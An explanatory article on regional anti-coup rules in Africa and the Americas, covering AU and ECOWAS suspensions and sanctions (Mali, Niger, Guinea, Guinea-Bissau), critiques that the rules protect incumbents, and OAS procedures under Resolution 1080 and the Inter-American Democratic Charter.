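# International anti-coup norms and how they reward election promises

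## What anti-coup rules are and where they came from

On 26 November 2025 the army of Guinea-Bissau, in West Africa, removed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and promised a return to civilian rule within a year. The new rulers planned a presidential election for December 2026. On the first anniversary of the takeover they moved the vote to 26 November 2028, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026).

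Since the 1990s, regional organisations and aid donors have adopted rules that penalise governments that come to power through coups. Under most of these rules, the penalty ends once the country holds an election or credibly schedules one. A general who has just seized power can therefore benefit from announcing an election date, whether or not the vote takes place then.

### Coups, self-coups and promissory coups

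A coup, short for coup d'état, is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or others within the state to remove the sitting head of government. Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, defines the word in nearly the same way. This definition includes failed attempts, even those that collapse within hours. Goemans and Marinov (2008), in *Putsch for Democracy*, exclude failed coups because the evidence for them often comes from governments with their own reasons to allege a plot. Their list of 233 coups between 1960 and 2004 also includes some takeovers by rebels, and its correlation with other lists ranges from 65 to 82 per cent. Any claim that coups have become rarer therefore depends somewhat on which list one uses.

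The group, usually of officers, that governs after a successful coup is a junta.

In a self-coup, a sitting leader seizes unlawful powers, typically by suspending the constitution, as President Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Outsiders find it hard to apply rules written for the overthrow of a government, because the government they recognised the day before is still in office.

Bermeo also coined the term "promissory coup" for coups that "frame the ouster of an elected government as a defense of democratic legality" and whose leaders publicly promise early elections. The term describes only what coup leaders announce, regardless of what they do later. In a supplemental list, Bermeo classifies Thailand's 2006 coup as promissory but not its 2014 coup, whose leaders made no reference to a future regime.

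### From tolerance to penalties

*Coups d'État in International Law* (2010) describes the view, held for most of the twentieth century, that international law did not cover transfers of power inside a state. Other governments dealt with whoever controlled the territory. The Organization of African Unity (OAU), founded by African states in 1963, did the same. Some of its members tried to shut out the new rulers of Ghana in 1966, Uganda in 1971, Liberia in 1980 and Chad in 1982, but they failed each time. A strict rule would have excluded many member governments. Between 1963 and the end of 1989, Africa had sixty-one successful coups, and more than half of its states lived at some point under soldiers who had displaced civilians.

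The large powers had no settled policy either. According to Goemans and Marinov, the United States and the former colonial powers sometimes helped coup plotters, sometimes thwarted them and sometimes did nothing. In 1962 President Kennedy supported a coup in Argentina and opposed one in Peru. While the Soviet Union existed, Western governments had strong reasons to overlook a friendly ruler's violations of the constitution.

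Those reasons disappeared with the Soviet Union. After 1989 the United States, Britain, France and the European Community came to believe that governments should be elected, and they began to make aid depend on it. They applied the condition unevenly, but poor countries are the most likely both to have coups and to need aid. ACCORD, a South African institute for conflict resolution, links the growth of the norm in Africa to the loss of foreign patrons. Outside pressure was only part of the reason for that growth, though. According to Kathryn Sturman, by about 2000 enough OAU members had come to respect at least the letter of constitutional democracy to carry a vote for rules protecting it. Sturman also credits officials in the OAU secretariat who campaigned for such rules.

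An early test came in Haiti in 1991, when soldiers and police overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the elected president, and took complete control of the country. By the old standard, that control should have been enough for recognition, but other states condemned the coup leaders, refused them normal diplomatic relations and would not seat their representatives at international organisations. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Recognition of States and Governments* (2008) recounts a 1992 argument by the lawyer Thomas Franck, who took this response as a sign that international law was acquiring a right to democratic government, so that recognition would increasingly depend on the consent of the governed.

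Most of the written instruments date from between 1991 and 2007. The Organization of American States (OAS) was the first regional organisation to act, with Resolution 1080 in 1991, and by the end of the decade its members had committed to suspending any state that had a coup. They added the Inter-American Democratic Charter in 2001. Levitt (2018), in *A Desultory Defense of Democracy*, examined every case between 1991 and 2002 in which members debated using either text and, as his title suggests, found their defence of democracy inconsistent. The European states made a comparable commitment in 1991. The US restriction on aid goes back to the mid-1980s, although Goemans and Marinov date it to 1997, the year of the spending act they cite. The Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, adopted its Millbrook Action Programme in 1995.

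African organizations developed their rules more slowly and took them further. The OAU dates its stand against coups to its Harare summit in July 1997, and its leaders adopted a formal decision at Algiers in July 1999. In the *Lome Declaration* (2000), they recorded their "grave concern" at a resurgence of coups and set out a common response. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted a protocol on democracy in December 2001. The African Union (AU), which replaced the OAU, kept the OAU's rules and expanded them in the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance of 2007.

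Researchers use the term "anti-coup norm" for the shared expectation that other states will reject and penalise governments that come to power by coup. *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* (Tansey 2017) traces how tolerance for coups declined from the early 1990s and how the new attitude entered "international rulebooks and laws". Under the norm, outsiders were expected to help return the ousted leader to office and to keep the coup leaders out of politics afterwards.

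Writing the norm down mattered because a shared attitude leaves each government free to decide, case by case, whether an event is a coup and how to respond. Tansey (2019), in *La institucionalización de normas según el denominador común más bajo*, argues that a written rule settles in advance which events call for a response and which measures are available, making it harder to treat like cases differently. The members of the United Nations Security Council never bound themselves to such a rule. They authorised force to restore Aristide in 1994, and in 1997 they demanded the return of the elected president of Sierra Leone. Yet the Council explicitly invoked the norm in resolutions or presidential statements on only seven of the forty-four successful coups that one widely used dataset records between 1991 and 2018. It issued neither on Pakistan in 1999, Thailand in 2006 or Egypt in 2013. Tansey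 finds that the Council was more likely to act where the UN was already involved or where trouble might spill over a border, and less likely to act where the country was strong or had powerful friends on the Council.

Not every region adopted an anti-coup rule. In 2007, the year of the African Charter, an advisory group proposed language on unconstitutional changes of government for the new charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The member governments left it out, so the charter had no such rule when Myanmar's army took power in February 2021. According to Plunkett and Tansey (2024), in *Norm waverers and norm enforcement*, China and Russia shielded the junta, Western states imposed sanctions, and ASEAN took more than eight months to bar the generals from its summits. Plunkett and Tansey think ASEAN barred them more out of concern for its own credibility than out of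 any attachment to the norm.

### Trigger, penalty and exit condition

An anti-coup rule has three parts. The trigger is the event or finding that brings a penalty into force. The penalty is whatever outsiders withhold, such as aid, trade or participation in an international body. For example, *Strengthening Democracy in Latin America* explains that thirty-three members of the OAS voted to suspend Honduras in 2009 partly to underline that its new government was illegitimate. The exit condition is what the penalised government must do for the penalty to end.

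At Millbrook, the Commonwealth (1995) set out a trigger, a response and an exit condition in a few lines. The trigger was a clear violation of the association's principles, especially the unconstitutional overthrow of an elected government. The response began with public disapproval from the Secretary-General and could grow more severe. The exit condition was the restoration of democracy, for which the text allowed up to two years. A group of eight foreign ministers would judge the violation and recommend what to do.

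Much of the argument about these rules concerns the exit condition, because it is the part a junta can still act on after the coup. By then the trigger is past and other people largely decide the size of the penalty, but the new rulers can still meet the condition or appear to be about to. Exit conditions vary widely. If outsiders insist that the ousted president return, as the Security Council did over Haiti and Sierra Leone, a coup leader who complies gives up everything the coup gained. If they ask only for constitutional order, as the Council did over Burundi in 1996 and Mauritania in 2008, a new election is enough. The ousted president stays out of office, and the officers or their allies can run unless another rule forbids it.

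The easier condition worked about as well as could be hoped in Niger. In 1999 Major Daouda Malam Wanke, whose presidential guard had just deposed the country's leader, assured the European Union that elections would come soon and asked for aid. He had little choice, because about 80 per cent of Niger's operating budget came from abroad. In July 2000, in the OAU's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, African leaders welcomed the restoration of democratic government by Niger's transitional authorities and also congratulated Guinea-Bissau.

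The Gambia's junta had taken power in 1994, and its leader, Yahya Jammeh, attended the summit that adopted the Millbrook programme. In its communiqué, the Commonwealth noted the Gambian government's plan to hold elections by July 1996 and offered help with the transition programme, which the Gambian authorities had drawn up themselves. The plan had brought an offer of assistance before anyone had voted.

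### Two claims about the effect

Supporters of the rules say that they deter coups. A plotter weighs the risk of failure against the value of power, and the prospect of lost aid, isolation and an early election makes power worth less. Goemans and Marinov make this argument and point out that the number of countries led by someone who had come to power through a coup fell from 42 in 1976 to 21 in 2004, even though most coups happen in poor countries and there were about as many of those as before. Plunkett and Tansey also think the evidence suggests that the norm has helped to reduce coup attempts. But other things changed around 1990 too, including the superpowers' readiness to sponsor coups, and the fall in numbers alone does not show which change caused it.

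The rival claim is that the rules change what coup leaders say but have little effect on the number of coups. On this view, officers still act on ambition, grievance or opportunity, but they have learned that publishing an election timetable is an easy way to reduce international pressure. There is some reason to distrust coup leaders' stated motives. Naunihal Singh of the U.S. Naval War College, who has interviewed coup-makers, recalls in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that some explained convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. Singh then learned that they had been plotting, or toying with the idea, years earlier, when the situation was very different.

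ACCORD counted more successful coups in Africa in 2021 than in any year since 1999, all of them under a framework meant to discourage coups. That count does little to show whether the rules never deterred coups or once did and then stopped working. Amani Africa's *Coup d'état continues to surge* blames lax and selective enforcement for making coups worthwhile again, and Singh's article *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) also holds that the norm has eroded.

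Goemans and Marinov's reasoning suggests how both claims can be partly true. Coups are usually over too quickly for outsiders to affect whether they succeed, but donors have months afterwards to press for a vote, while the junta is short of money and unsure of its hold on power. Some plotters foresee this pressure and never attempt a coup, while others go ahead and call elections. If the officers who drop out are mainly those who wanted to rule indefinitely, a larger share of the remaining coups will come with promises of elections, some of them sincere. A rise in promises is therefore not evidence for or against deterrence, and it is also not the same as a rise in elections, since Goemans and Marinov count only competitive elections that a country held.

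It also matters whom the coup removes. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) note that some researchers regard coups against autocrats, such as Portugal's in 1974, as an opening for democracy. Anyone who shares that view will mind less if the rules fail to prevent such a coup but do lead to an election. The two claims differ mainly over the number of attempts. If the rules deter coups, attempts should have fallen, and fallen most in the countries that depend most on what outsiders can withhold. If coup leaders have learned only what to say, attempts should have held steady while the announcements changed.

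## How the African Union and ECOWAS punish coups

The African Union and ECOWAS usually penalise coups in West Africa. The African Union, to which all African states belong, bars the new government from its meetings. ECOWAS, the West African bloc, can do the same, and it has also closed borders and frozen juntas' money. Both ask for a return to constitutional order, but neither has defined that closely, which is much of the reason juntas benefit from announcing an election timetable.

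### What counts as an unconstitutional change

The African Union (AU) penalises an "unconstitutional change of government", a legal category that covers more than coups. The Lomé Declaration of the Organisation of African Unity, the AU's predecessor, listed four such changes: a military coup against an elected government, the replacement of such a government by mercenaries, its replacement by rebels, and an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free election. Article 23 of the *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, which took effect in 2012, repeats these four and adds a fifth, changing the constitution or the law in a way that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government".

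The coup clause covers only coups against "a democratically elected government", so read literally it leaves out a coup against a dictator or another junta. The AU has not read it that way. In May 2021 Assimi Goïta, the colonel who had led Mali's coup the previous August and was now vice-president, arrested the interim president and prime minister. Neither had been elected, but the AU still suspended Mali. Article 30 of the AU's founding treaty, the OAU's *Constitutive Act* (2001), gave it a firmer basis for doing so, because it shuts out governments that come to power "through unconstitutional means", whatever they replaced. Serugo and Kahombo, in *Taking Stock of African Union's Sanctions against Unconstitutional Change of Government*, also point to the words "inter alia" at the start of Article 23, which let the AU add cases to the list.

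Uprisings are harder to classify because soldiers often complete the overthrow that protesters began. In Madagascar in October 2025, after weeks of protests led by young people, an elite army unit joined the demonstrators and President Andry Rajoelina fled. The High Constitutional Court declared the presidency vacant and transferred it to Colonel Michael Randrianirina. Saeed and Weldemariam's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* reports that the AU suspended Madagascar, while the Southern African Development Community, the country's regional bloc, declined to.

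Odinkalu (2025), in *A ruler's shield?*, describes an AU proposal for handling cases in which protests bring down a government. If civilians alone force the government to resign, the AU would impose no penalty. If soldiers take power after a resignation, the AU would set them a deadline for a return to normal rule. It would treat the event as unconstitutional only if the soldiers took up the protesters' demand and forced the leader out themselves. Applying these rules requires knowing whether the president left before or after the army acted, and in Madagascar the two happened almost together. Member states once tried to settle the matter by treaty. A 2012 draft on international crimes exempted peaceful uprisings, but according to Serugo and Kahombo, governments could not agree on the exemption and deleted it in 2014.

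### From condemnation to readmission

The head of state who chairs the AU that year and the chairperson of the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, respond first. They condemn the takeover and call for a quick return to constitutional order. The Peace and Security Council, made up of fifteen member states, decides whether to suspend the country. Under Article 25 of the Charter, it must do so once it has observed an unconstitutional change and "diplomatic initiatives have failed". This condition could allow weeks of talks before any penalty, but the Council usually acts within days.

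The AU's full Assembly of heads of state can also penalise any member that instigated or supported a coup in another country. Serugo and Kahombo find that the AU has never used this power. It could have used it in 2003, when General François Bozizé overthrew the president of the Central African Republic. Gabon, the Republic of Congo and Chad recognised the new government while the AU was suspending it.

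Under the Lomé Declaration, a suspended government loses its seat in the bodies that make policy, which then meant the Assembly, the Council of Ministers and the committee that handled conflicts. The Constitutive Act widened the exclusion to "the activities of the Union". The country remains a member and must still pay its contributions and respect human rights, and AU officials continue to talk to its rulers. Suspension itself does not stop trade, aid or bank transfers. The junta does lose standing and a platform, and donors may take the AU's decision as a cue for their own.

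The Lomé Declaration gives coup leaders up to six months to restore constitutional order, and their country remains suspended during that time. Meanwhile, the Secretary-General should gather facts and contact the new rulers to begin "ascertaining their intentions regarding the restoration of constitutional order". Respected African leaders should add "discreet moral pressure". This procedure requires officials to ask a junta what it plans, and the obvious answer is a transition timetable, which is a schedule for returning to elected government.

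The OAU envisaged limited sanctions on the rulers of a regime that "stubbornly refuses" to restore constitutional order after six months. These could include visa bans, fewer contacts between governments and restrictions on trade, but were not supposed to harm ordinary citizens disproportionately. A five-member sub-committee would monitor compliance, and the Peace and Security Council set up its own sanctions committee in 2009. An election timetable helps the junta here too, because officers who have published a date have not plainly refused to restore constitutional order. The Charter allows the Assembly to go further and impose "punitive economic measures", but it sets no six-month deadline. The AU also has no currency or market of its own to exclude a member from, so such measures work only if neighbouring states carry them out.

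Article 25(4) of the Charter bars those who carried out an unconstitutional change from standing in the election that restores democracy and from holding a responsible position in their country's political institutions. AU leaders had already adopted the ban on standing in a 2010 decision addressed to every member, whether or not it had ratified the Charter. The bar matters more than any other clause for a coup leader's incentives, because a general who seizes the presidency and promises an election must give up the office when that election is held. Without the bar, the general could organise and win the election, and the penalty would end with the general still president. Other parts of Article 25 forbid members to shelter the perpetrators and require members to prosecute or extradite them. A 2014 treaty, the Malabo Protocol, would let an African court try the perpetrators, but too few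 states have ratified it for it to take effect.

No clause voids an election that a coup leader wins. Enforcement depends on whether the AU then refuses to readmit the country, and army-backed rulers have stood and won in Egypt, Chad and Gabon. The most recent example is Guinea, where Mamady Doumbouya led the 2021 coup, held a constitutional referendum in September 2025, won the presidential election that December and took the oath on 17 January 2026. Five days later, according to Saeed and Weldemariam, the Peace and Security Council congratulated him and lifted Guinea's suspension.

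Article 26 requires the Council to lift sanctions "once the situation that led to the suspension is resolved". The Charter has no test for when that has happened and does not require the ousted president's return, so the Council is free to readmit a state whose coup leader has won an election. Serugo and Kahombo find that in most cases the AU and the regional blocs fail to restore the overthrown government, and the new rulers keep power by winning an election. Bozizé did this before the Charter barred coup leaders from standing. He won the 2005 election with 64.6 per cent of the vote, and the Central African Republic got its seat back. Doumbouya also kept power by winning an election, when the bar had been in the Charter for almost nineteen years.

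### Suspensions since 2019

The AU has imposed ten suspensions on eight countries since the start of 2019. The last column shows the month the AU ended each suspension or, if it has not, the latest month in which the suspension was clearly still in force.

| Country | What happened | Suspended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Generals removed Omar al-Bashir, and security forces later killed protesters | June 2019 | Lifted September 2019 |
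| Mali | Coup against President Keïta | August 2020 | Lifted October 2020 |
| Mali | Goïta removed the interim leaders | June 2021 | In force, July 2026 |
| Guinea | Coup against President Condé | September 2021 | Lifted January 2026 |
| Sudan | Army dissolved the transitional government | October 2021 | In force, October 2026 |
| Burkina Faso | Coup against President Kaboré | January 2022 | In force, early 2026 |
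| Niger | Coup against President Bazoum | August 2023 | In force, early 2026 |
| Gabon | Coup against President Bongo | August 2023 | Lifted April 2025 |
| Madagascar | Army unit sided with protesters and its colonel took office | October 2025 | In force, June 2026 |
| Guinea-Bissau | Coup against President Embaló | November 2025 | In force, December 2026 |

Six suspensions therefore appear to remain in force in late 2026. Mali's has lasted more than five years, ten times the six-month period in the Lomé Declaration. When AU Commission chairperson Mahmoud Ali Youssouf visited Bamako in July 2026, the Peace and Security Council was still seeking talks on a credible transition timetable (*Union africaine*, 2026). In October, Sudan's foreign minister argued that it was up to the AU to correct its position and restore the country's full membership (allAfrica, *Foreign Minister*, 2026). In December,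 Youssouf objected when Guinea-Bissau postponed its vote (Bassene, *Crise politique en Guinée-Bissau*, 2026).

The two shortest suspensions ended without an election. In 2019 Sudan's generals agreed to share power with civilians and accepted a civilian prime minister. In 2020 Mali's officers appointed a civilian-led government and promised to hand over power within eighteen months. The AU accepted these arrangements and readmitted both countries, but in each the army later removed the civilians. A promise backed by a civilian cabinet thus led to readmission faster than a completed election did in Guinea, although Guinea's soldiers had first governed openly for four years.

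Chad does not appear in the table. When President Idriss Déby died in April 2021, the army passed over the constitutional succession and installed his son at the head of a military council. The AU accepted the argument that Chad faced an armed attack from abroad and did not suspend it. Odinkalu contrasts this with Burkina Faso, which the AU suspended nine months later even though jihadist groups had been attacking it for years. The difference is hard to defend from the texts, since neither the Lomé Declaration nor Article 23 has an exception for countries at war.

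Suspension can also hinder the AU itself. Saeed and Weldemariam describe how suspending Sudan made it harder for the AU to deal directly with the people who would have to end the country's civil war, so officials used technical meetings and multilateral forums to reach a government they would not recognise. A suspension that lasts for years makes this problem worse, which weakens the case for waiting until the exit condition is properly met.

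### ECOWAS and the shared central bank

An ECOWAS protocol of December 1999 allowed the bloc to send troops into a member state, without that state's consent, after the "overthrow or attempted overthrow of a democratically elected government". ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) then set out shared constitutional principles. Leaders may take power only through free elections, serving soldiers may not run for office, and members must show "zero tolerance for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means". The presidents who signed it included Mathieu Kérékou of Benin, Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso and Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia, who had all first taken power in coups.

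Article 45 of that protocol applies when democracy is "abruptly brought to an end by any means" or when there is massive violation of human rights. The heads of state may then impose sanctions of increasing severity. They can refuse to support the country's candidates for posts in international organisations, refuse to hold ECOWAS meetings there, and finally suspend the country from all ECOWAS decision-making bodies. A suspended country still has to pay its dues, and ECOWAS must "monitor, encourage and support" its return to constitutional order.

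This scale of sanctions does not include closing borders or freezing accounts. ECOWAS added heavier sanctions in a 2012 act, but economic pressure by neighbours already had some legal backing. After Burundi's 1996 coup, nearby states blockaded the landlocked country, and a Burundian organisation complained to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. As Odinkalu recounts, the Commission upheld the blockade on the ground that the coup had breached the region's peace as well as Burundi's.

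The heavier measures hurt because Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso and five other ECOWAS countries belong to a monetary union with one currency, the West African CFA franc. A single central bank in Dakar issues the currency and holds an account for each government. Each government also borrows by selling bonds to banks throughout the union. When the central bank freezes a government's account, the finance ministry cannot spend the balance or easily sell new bonds. It also cannot print money to cover the gap, which most governments under sanctions can do.

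Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso are especially vulnerable to border closures because they are landlocked, and much of what they import arrives by lorry from ports in Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo and Benin. Losing its vote at summits may embarrass a junta, but a closed border raises market prices within weeks. Guinea has its own coast and currency, so it has much less to fear from economic sanctions.

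### Mali and Niger

Mali's junta had promised an election for February 2022, but as the date approached it proposed a transition of up to five more years. On 9 January 2022 the ECOWAS leaders imposed a set of sanctions that Serugo and Kahombo reproduce. Member states recalled their ambassadors, closed their land and air borders with Mali and stopped commercial and financial transactions with it. They froze the Malian state's assets in the region's central and commercial banks, along with its companies' assets in the commercial banks, and cut Mali off from the regional development banks. Food, medicine, medical supplies, fuel and electricity could still cross the borders.

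Mali's government kept paying its civil servants but could not service its regional debt, and by the summer it had defaulted on more than 300 million dollars. The economy still grew by about 3.5 per cent that year, partly because Mali's main export, gold, is flown to buyers outside West Africa. The blockade also had gaps, because Guinea, under its own junta, kept its border open, and Mauritania, which had left ECOWAS in 2000, was not bound by the sanctions.

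In March 2022 the court of the West African monetary union ordered the suspension of some of the sanctions on Mali. The West African leaders did not lift the financial measures until 3 July, so Odinkalu's claim that the sanctions regime "effectively collapsed" in March seems too strong. By July the junta had changed its offer, publishing an electoral law and a timetable with a presidential election in February 2024, and the leaders responded by reopening the borders and releasing Mali's frozen funds. They kept Mali suspended from ECOWAS bodies and left sanctions on individuals in place pending a return to constitutional order. The junta did not hold the election in February 2024.

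In Niger, ECOWAS initially set a harder condition, that the coup leaders reinstate the president. General Abdourahamane Tiani, the head of the presidential guard, detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. Four days later, ECOWAS leaders gave the officers one week to comply and threatened to use force if they did not. They also closed borders and airspace, halted trade and froze the state's assets. Nigeria cut off its electricity exports to Niger, which had met about 70 per cent of the country's demand. In August, ECOWAS leaders ordered a standby force to prepare. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against them.

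ECOWAS never sent the force. It rejected Tiani's offer of a transition of no more than three years, but by December its leaders had moved from demanding Bazoum's return to asking for a short transition. On 28 January 2024, Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. On 24 February, ECOWAS lifted the border closure, the flight ban and most of the financial sanctions on Niger, citing humanitarian reasons, although Bazoum was still a prisoner and the junta had set no election date.

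The sanctions had done more damage in Niger than in Mali. The junta cut its 2023 budget by 40 per cent, and by February 2024 Niger had missed more than 500 million dollars in debt payments. Before the coup the World Bank had expected growth of 6.9 per cent for 2023, and it later estimated growth at about 2 per cent. France, the European Union and other donors suspended aid in the same weeks, so ECOWAS caused only part of that shortfall. Lorries carrying food and medicine waited at the border with Benin, the kind of harm to ordinary people that the drafters at Lomé had wanted to avoid.

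Niger conceded less than Mali despite heavier sanctions, and two differences help explain why. First, ECOWAS asked Mali's officers for an election date and a plausible plan, which they could supply without giving up power. It asked Niger's officers to reinstate Bazoum, which would have meant losing their positions and perhaps their freedom. Second, Niger's officers had allies by 2023 and could threaten to leave ECOWAS together with them. A timetable was Mali's easiest way out of sanctions in 2022, but a credible threat to leave proved even easier for Niger. Two cases cannot settle which difference mattered more, but they count against the simple view that heavier sanctions produce firmer promises.

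### What the three departures changed

The 1993 ECOWAS treaty requires a state that wants to leave to give a year's notice and meet its obligations during that year. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger declared that they were leaving immediately, but ECOWAS applied the notice period, and their departures took effect on 29 January 2025.

An outside organisation's leverage over a junta comes only from what the junta depends on. ECOWAS has lost some of its leverage over the three countries because it can no longer suspend or exclude them, deny them posts or invoke the protocol against them. It keeps some because it asked its remaining members to continue accepting the three countries' passports and admitting their goods on the old terms. That concession protects traders on both sides, and ECOWAS could in principle withdraw it.

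The three states stayed in the monetary union, so the central bank in Dakar still holds their accounts and could technically freeze them. A freeze is less likely politically, because soldiers have governed four of the union's eight members since the coup in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025. The departures may have weakened ECOWAS more by making it reluctant to punish its remaining members. Any government facing a blockade now knows that three neighbours left ECOWAS and that the sanctions on one of them ended within a month of the announcement that they would leave. In the weeks after the coup in Guinea-Bissau, ECOWAS suspended the country and threatened sanctions on individuals, but it did not repeat the border closures and asset freezes of 2022 and 2023.

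Less than two weeks after that coup, ECOWAS used force in Benin. On 7 December 2025, soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Loyal units held the presidency, and the government asked Nigeria for help. Nigerian aircraft struck the mutineers, and ECOWAS ordered in troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone. The attempt had failed by the end of the day.

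Armed help of this kind lowers a plotter's chance of success, while sanctions lower the value of holding power after a coup has succeeded. Sanctions also need a condition for lifting them, which encourages juntas to promise elections. When force arrives during the attempt, no junta exists yet to offer a timetable, and nobody has to judge whether an election was free. But force is practical only under conditions that sanctions don't require. In Benin, the president was still at liberty and could invite foreign troops, part of the army was fighting for the government, and Nigeria was next door with aircraft ready. In Niger, the president was a captive and the army command had endorsed the coup within a day, so intervention would have meant invading the country against its own army.

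### Whether the rules shield incumbents

The main objection to these rules is that they punish coups but not governments that weaken democracy, and Benin is an example. Before the rescue, electoral rules had kept the largest opposition party's candidate out of the coming presidential election, and in November 2025 parliament had lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven. ECOWAS did not send aircraft or impose sanctions over either.

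Odinkalu argues that such selectivity has turned the norm into protection for whoever is already in office. On Odinkalu's account, the African norm of the 1990s contained three commitments: leaders should come to power through credible elections, they should not stay indefinitely, and nobody should overthrow a leader who respects the first two. It makes little sense to forbid the violent removal of a president while tolerating rigged votes and abolished term limits, which leave no lawful way to remove one. Odinkalu writes that African institutions have enforced the third commitment and neglected the other two.

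The drafting history gives this some support. The committee that prepared the Lomé Declaration proposed a longer definition that would have covered governments that refuse to call elections when their term ends, manipulate the constitution to prevent a change of government, or rig the vote. In a decision adopted alongside the declaration, the OAU heads of state chose "to restrict the definition" to four events. In three of these, someone else removes an incumbent by force, and only the fourth, refusing to leave after an election defeat, is something an incumbent does.

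Incumbents in eighteen African states removed or altered term limits twenty-four times between 2002 and 2020, according to an Africa Center for Strategic Studies count cited by Odinkalu. One of the last was President Alpha Condé of Guinea, whose new constitution in 2020 reset the count of terms and set off widespread unrest. The AU did not suspend Guinea for that, but it did suspend Guinea the following year, when Doumbouya's soldiers removed Condé. In Burundi, a Constitutional Court ruling let President Pierre Nkurunziza take a third term in 2015. The East African Court of Justice found in November 2021, more than a year after Nkurunziza's death, that the ruling had violated the East African Community's treaty.

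Odinkalu's example of The Gambia is weaker. In 2000 the African Commission condemned the country's 1994 coup as a violation of the people's right to choose their government, without considering how long the ousted president, Dawda Jawara, had been in power. Odinkalu doubts that Gambians had any lawful way to remove him after more than two decades as president. But Jawara had won several elections against opposition parties, and his long tenure alone does not prove that voters could not have removed him.

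The treaties restrict incumbents as well as those who try to overthrow them. Article 23 of the Charter covers illegal means of "accessing or maintaining power". Despite some members' objections during the drafting, its fifth item restores an abuse that the heads of state had cut from the list at Lomé. Article 10 requires a national consensus for constitutional amendments, through a referendum if necessary. The ECOWAS protocol rejects power "maintained" by unconstitutional means and forbids substantial changes to electoral law in the six months before a vote unless most political actors agree.

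Burkina Faso once applied this part of the Charter against a former ruling party. In 2014 President Compaoré, who had signed the ECOWAS protocol, tried to remove the term limit and fell to an uprising that the army supported. The following year the Constitutional Council relied on the Charter and a new electoral law to exclude candidates who had backed his attempt, as Serugo and Kahombo describe. The ECOWAS Court of Justice had ruled against such exclusions a month earlier. It held that penalties for an unconstitutional change should apply to regimes, states and possibly their leaders, and should not take away the rights of ordinary citizens.

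Odinkalu would accept most of this reply, since *A ruler's shield?* criticizes how institutions apply the rules and proposes enforcing all of them. The text answers the charge that the norm was designed for incumbents, but not the charge that they have captured it. Every suspension in the table above followed a move by soldiers, and none followed a constitutional amendment. The wording helps explain this. Anyone can see that a president is under arrest, but governments have to judge whether an amendment infringes "the principles of democratic change", and some of them have passed similar amendments.

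Enforcing the neglected clauses would also carry a risk. If the ban on coups lapsed whenever an incumbent had lost legitimacy, every plotter would have a reason to claim that this had happened, and leaders of promissory coups would gain a legal defence. Odinkalu does not propose such an exception. It would be safer to penalise the incumbent's abuse separately, early enough that officers cannot use it as a pretext. ECOWAS came close to a rule of this kind in 2015, when its leaders considered limiting presidents throughout the region to two terms, but they dropped the plan after The Gambia and Togo objected. By then, Jammeh had governed The Gambia for twenty-one years and the Gnassingbé family had governed Togo for forty-eight.

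## How the Inter-American Democratic Charter works

The OAS, the regional body for the Americas, can also suspend a government from its meetings. Suspension requires a two-thirds vote of its members, whereas the African Union's Peace and Security Council can decide alone. The OAS has suspended one state under the Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001, Honduras in 2009. In most other crises its members have negotiated, and leaders can use the offer of an election to bargain.

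### Resolution 1080 and the Washington Protocol

According to *Democratic legitimacy as a criterion for recognizing a government*, American states made promoting representative democracy one of the OAS's purposes in a 1985 treaty amendment. They had no set procedure for responding to a coup until June 1991, when they adopted Resolution 1080. Under the OAS's *AG/RES. 1080 (XXI-O/91)* (1991), the Secretary General must convene the Permanent Council, made up of members' ambassadors, after any "sudden or irregular interruption" of the democratic process or of an elected government's legitimate exercise of power. The ambassadors examine the events and can call a meeting of foreign ministers or a special session of the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. All this must happen within ten days.

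The resolution sets a trigger and a deadline, but ministers choose the penalty and exit condition case by case. The Permanent Council first used it on 30 September 1991, when it summoned the ministers over the coup in Haiti, according to a United Nations document. Just over a week later, the ministers recommended a trade embargo.

In December 1992 OAS members adopted the Washington Protocol, formally the *Protocol of Amendment to the Charter of the Organization of American States*, which lets them suspend a country if someone has overthrown its "democratically constituted government" by force. Mexico recorded its opposition, arguing that isolating a country would not strengthen its democracy. The amendment took effect in September 1997.

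The Protocol's trigger, overthrow by force, is narrower than Resolution 1080's. Ministers had already used Resolution 1080 in response to President Fujimori's self-coup in Peru, which the Protocol would not have covered. A Canadian minister's statement of April 2002, on openparliament.ca, describes Resolution 1080 as a mechanism for dealing with overthrow by force, but that description fits the Protocol better.

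### What the Charter added

Ratzlaff's *25 años defendiendo la democracia* (2026) traces the Democratic Charter to Fujimori's self-coup. Its drafters wanted protection against elected leaders who aspired to dictatorship as well as military coups. Member states adopted it in Lima on 11 September 2001, and its first article gives the peoples of the Americas "a right to democracy". According to Lagos and Rudy's *In Defense of Democracy*, this turned a right that citizens held within their own countries into a collective one that other states could defend.

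The procedure that the OAS adopted runs from requests for help to suspension and readmission.

| Article | Situation | Who may act | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A government believes its democratic process or its legitimate power is at risk | That government | Ask the Secretary General or the Permanent Council for help |
| 18 | Events may affect democracy in a member state | The Secretary General or the Permanent Council, with the government's prior consent | Arrange visits, after which the Council assesses the situation |
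| 20 | An unconstitutional "alteration" seriously impairs democracy | Any member state or the Secretary General | Request a meeting of the Permanent Council, which can try diplomacy and call a special General Assembly |
| 21 | An unconstitutional "interruption" has occurred and diplomacy has failed | Two-thirds of member states, in a special General Assembly | Suspend the state |
| 22 | The situation behind the suspension is over | Any member state or the Secretary General proposes, and two-thirds of member states decide | Lift the suspension |

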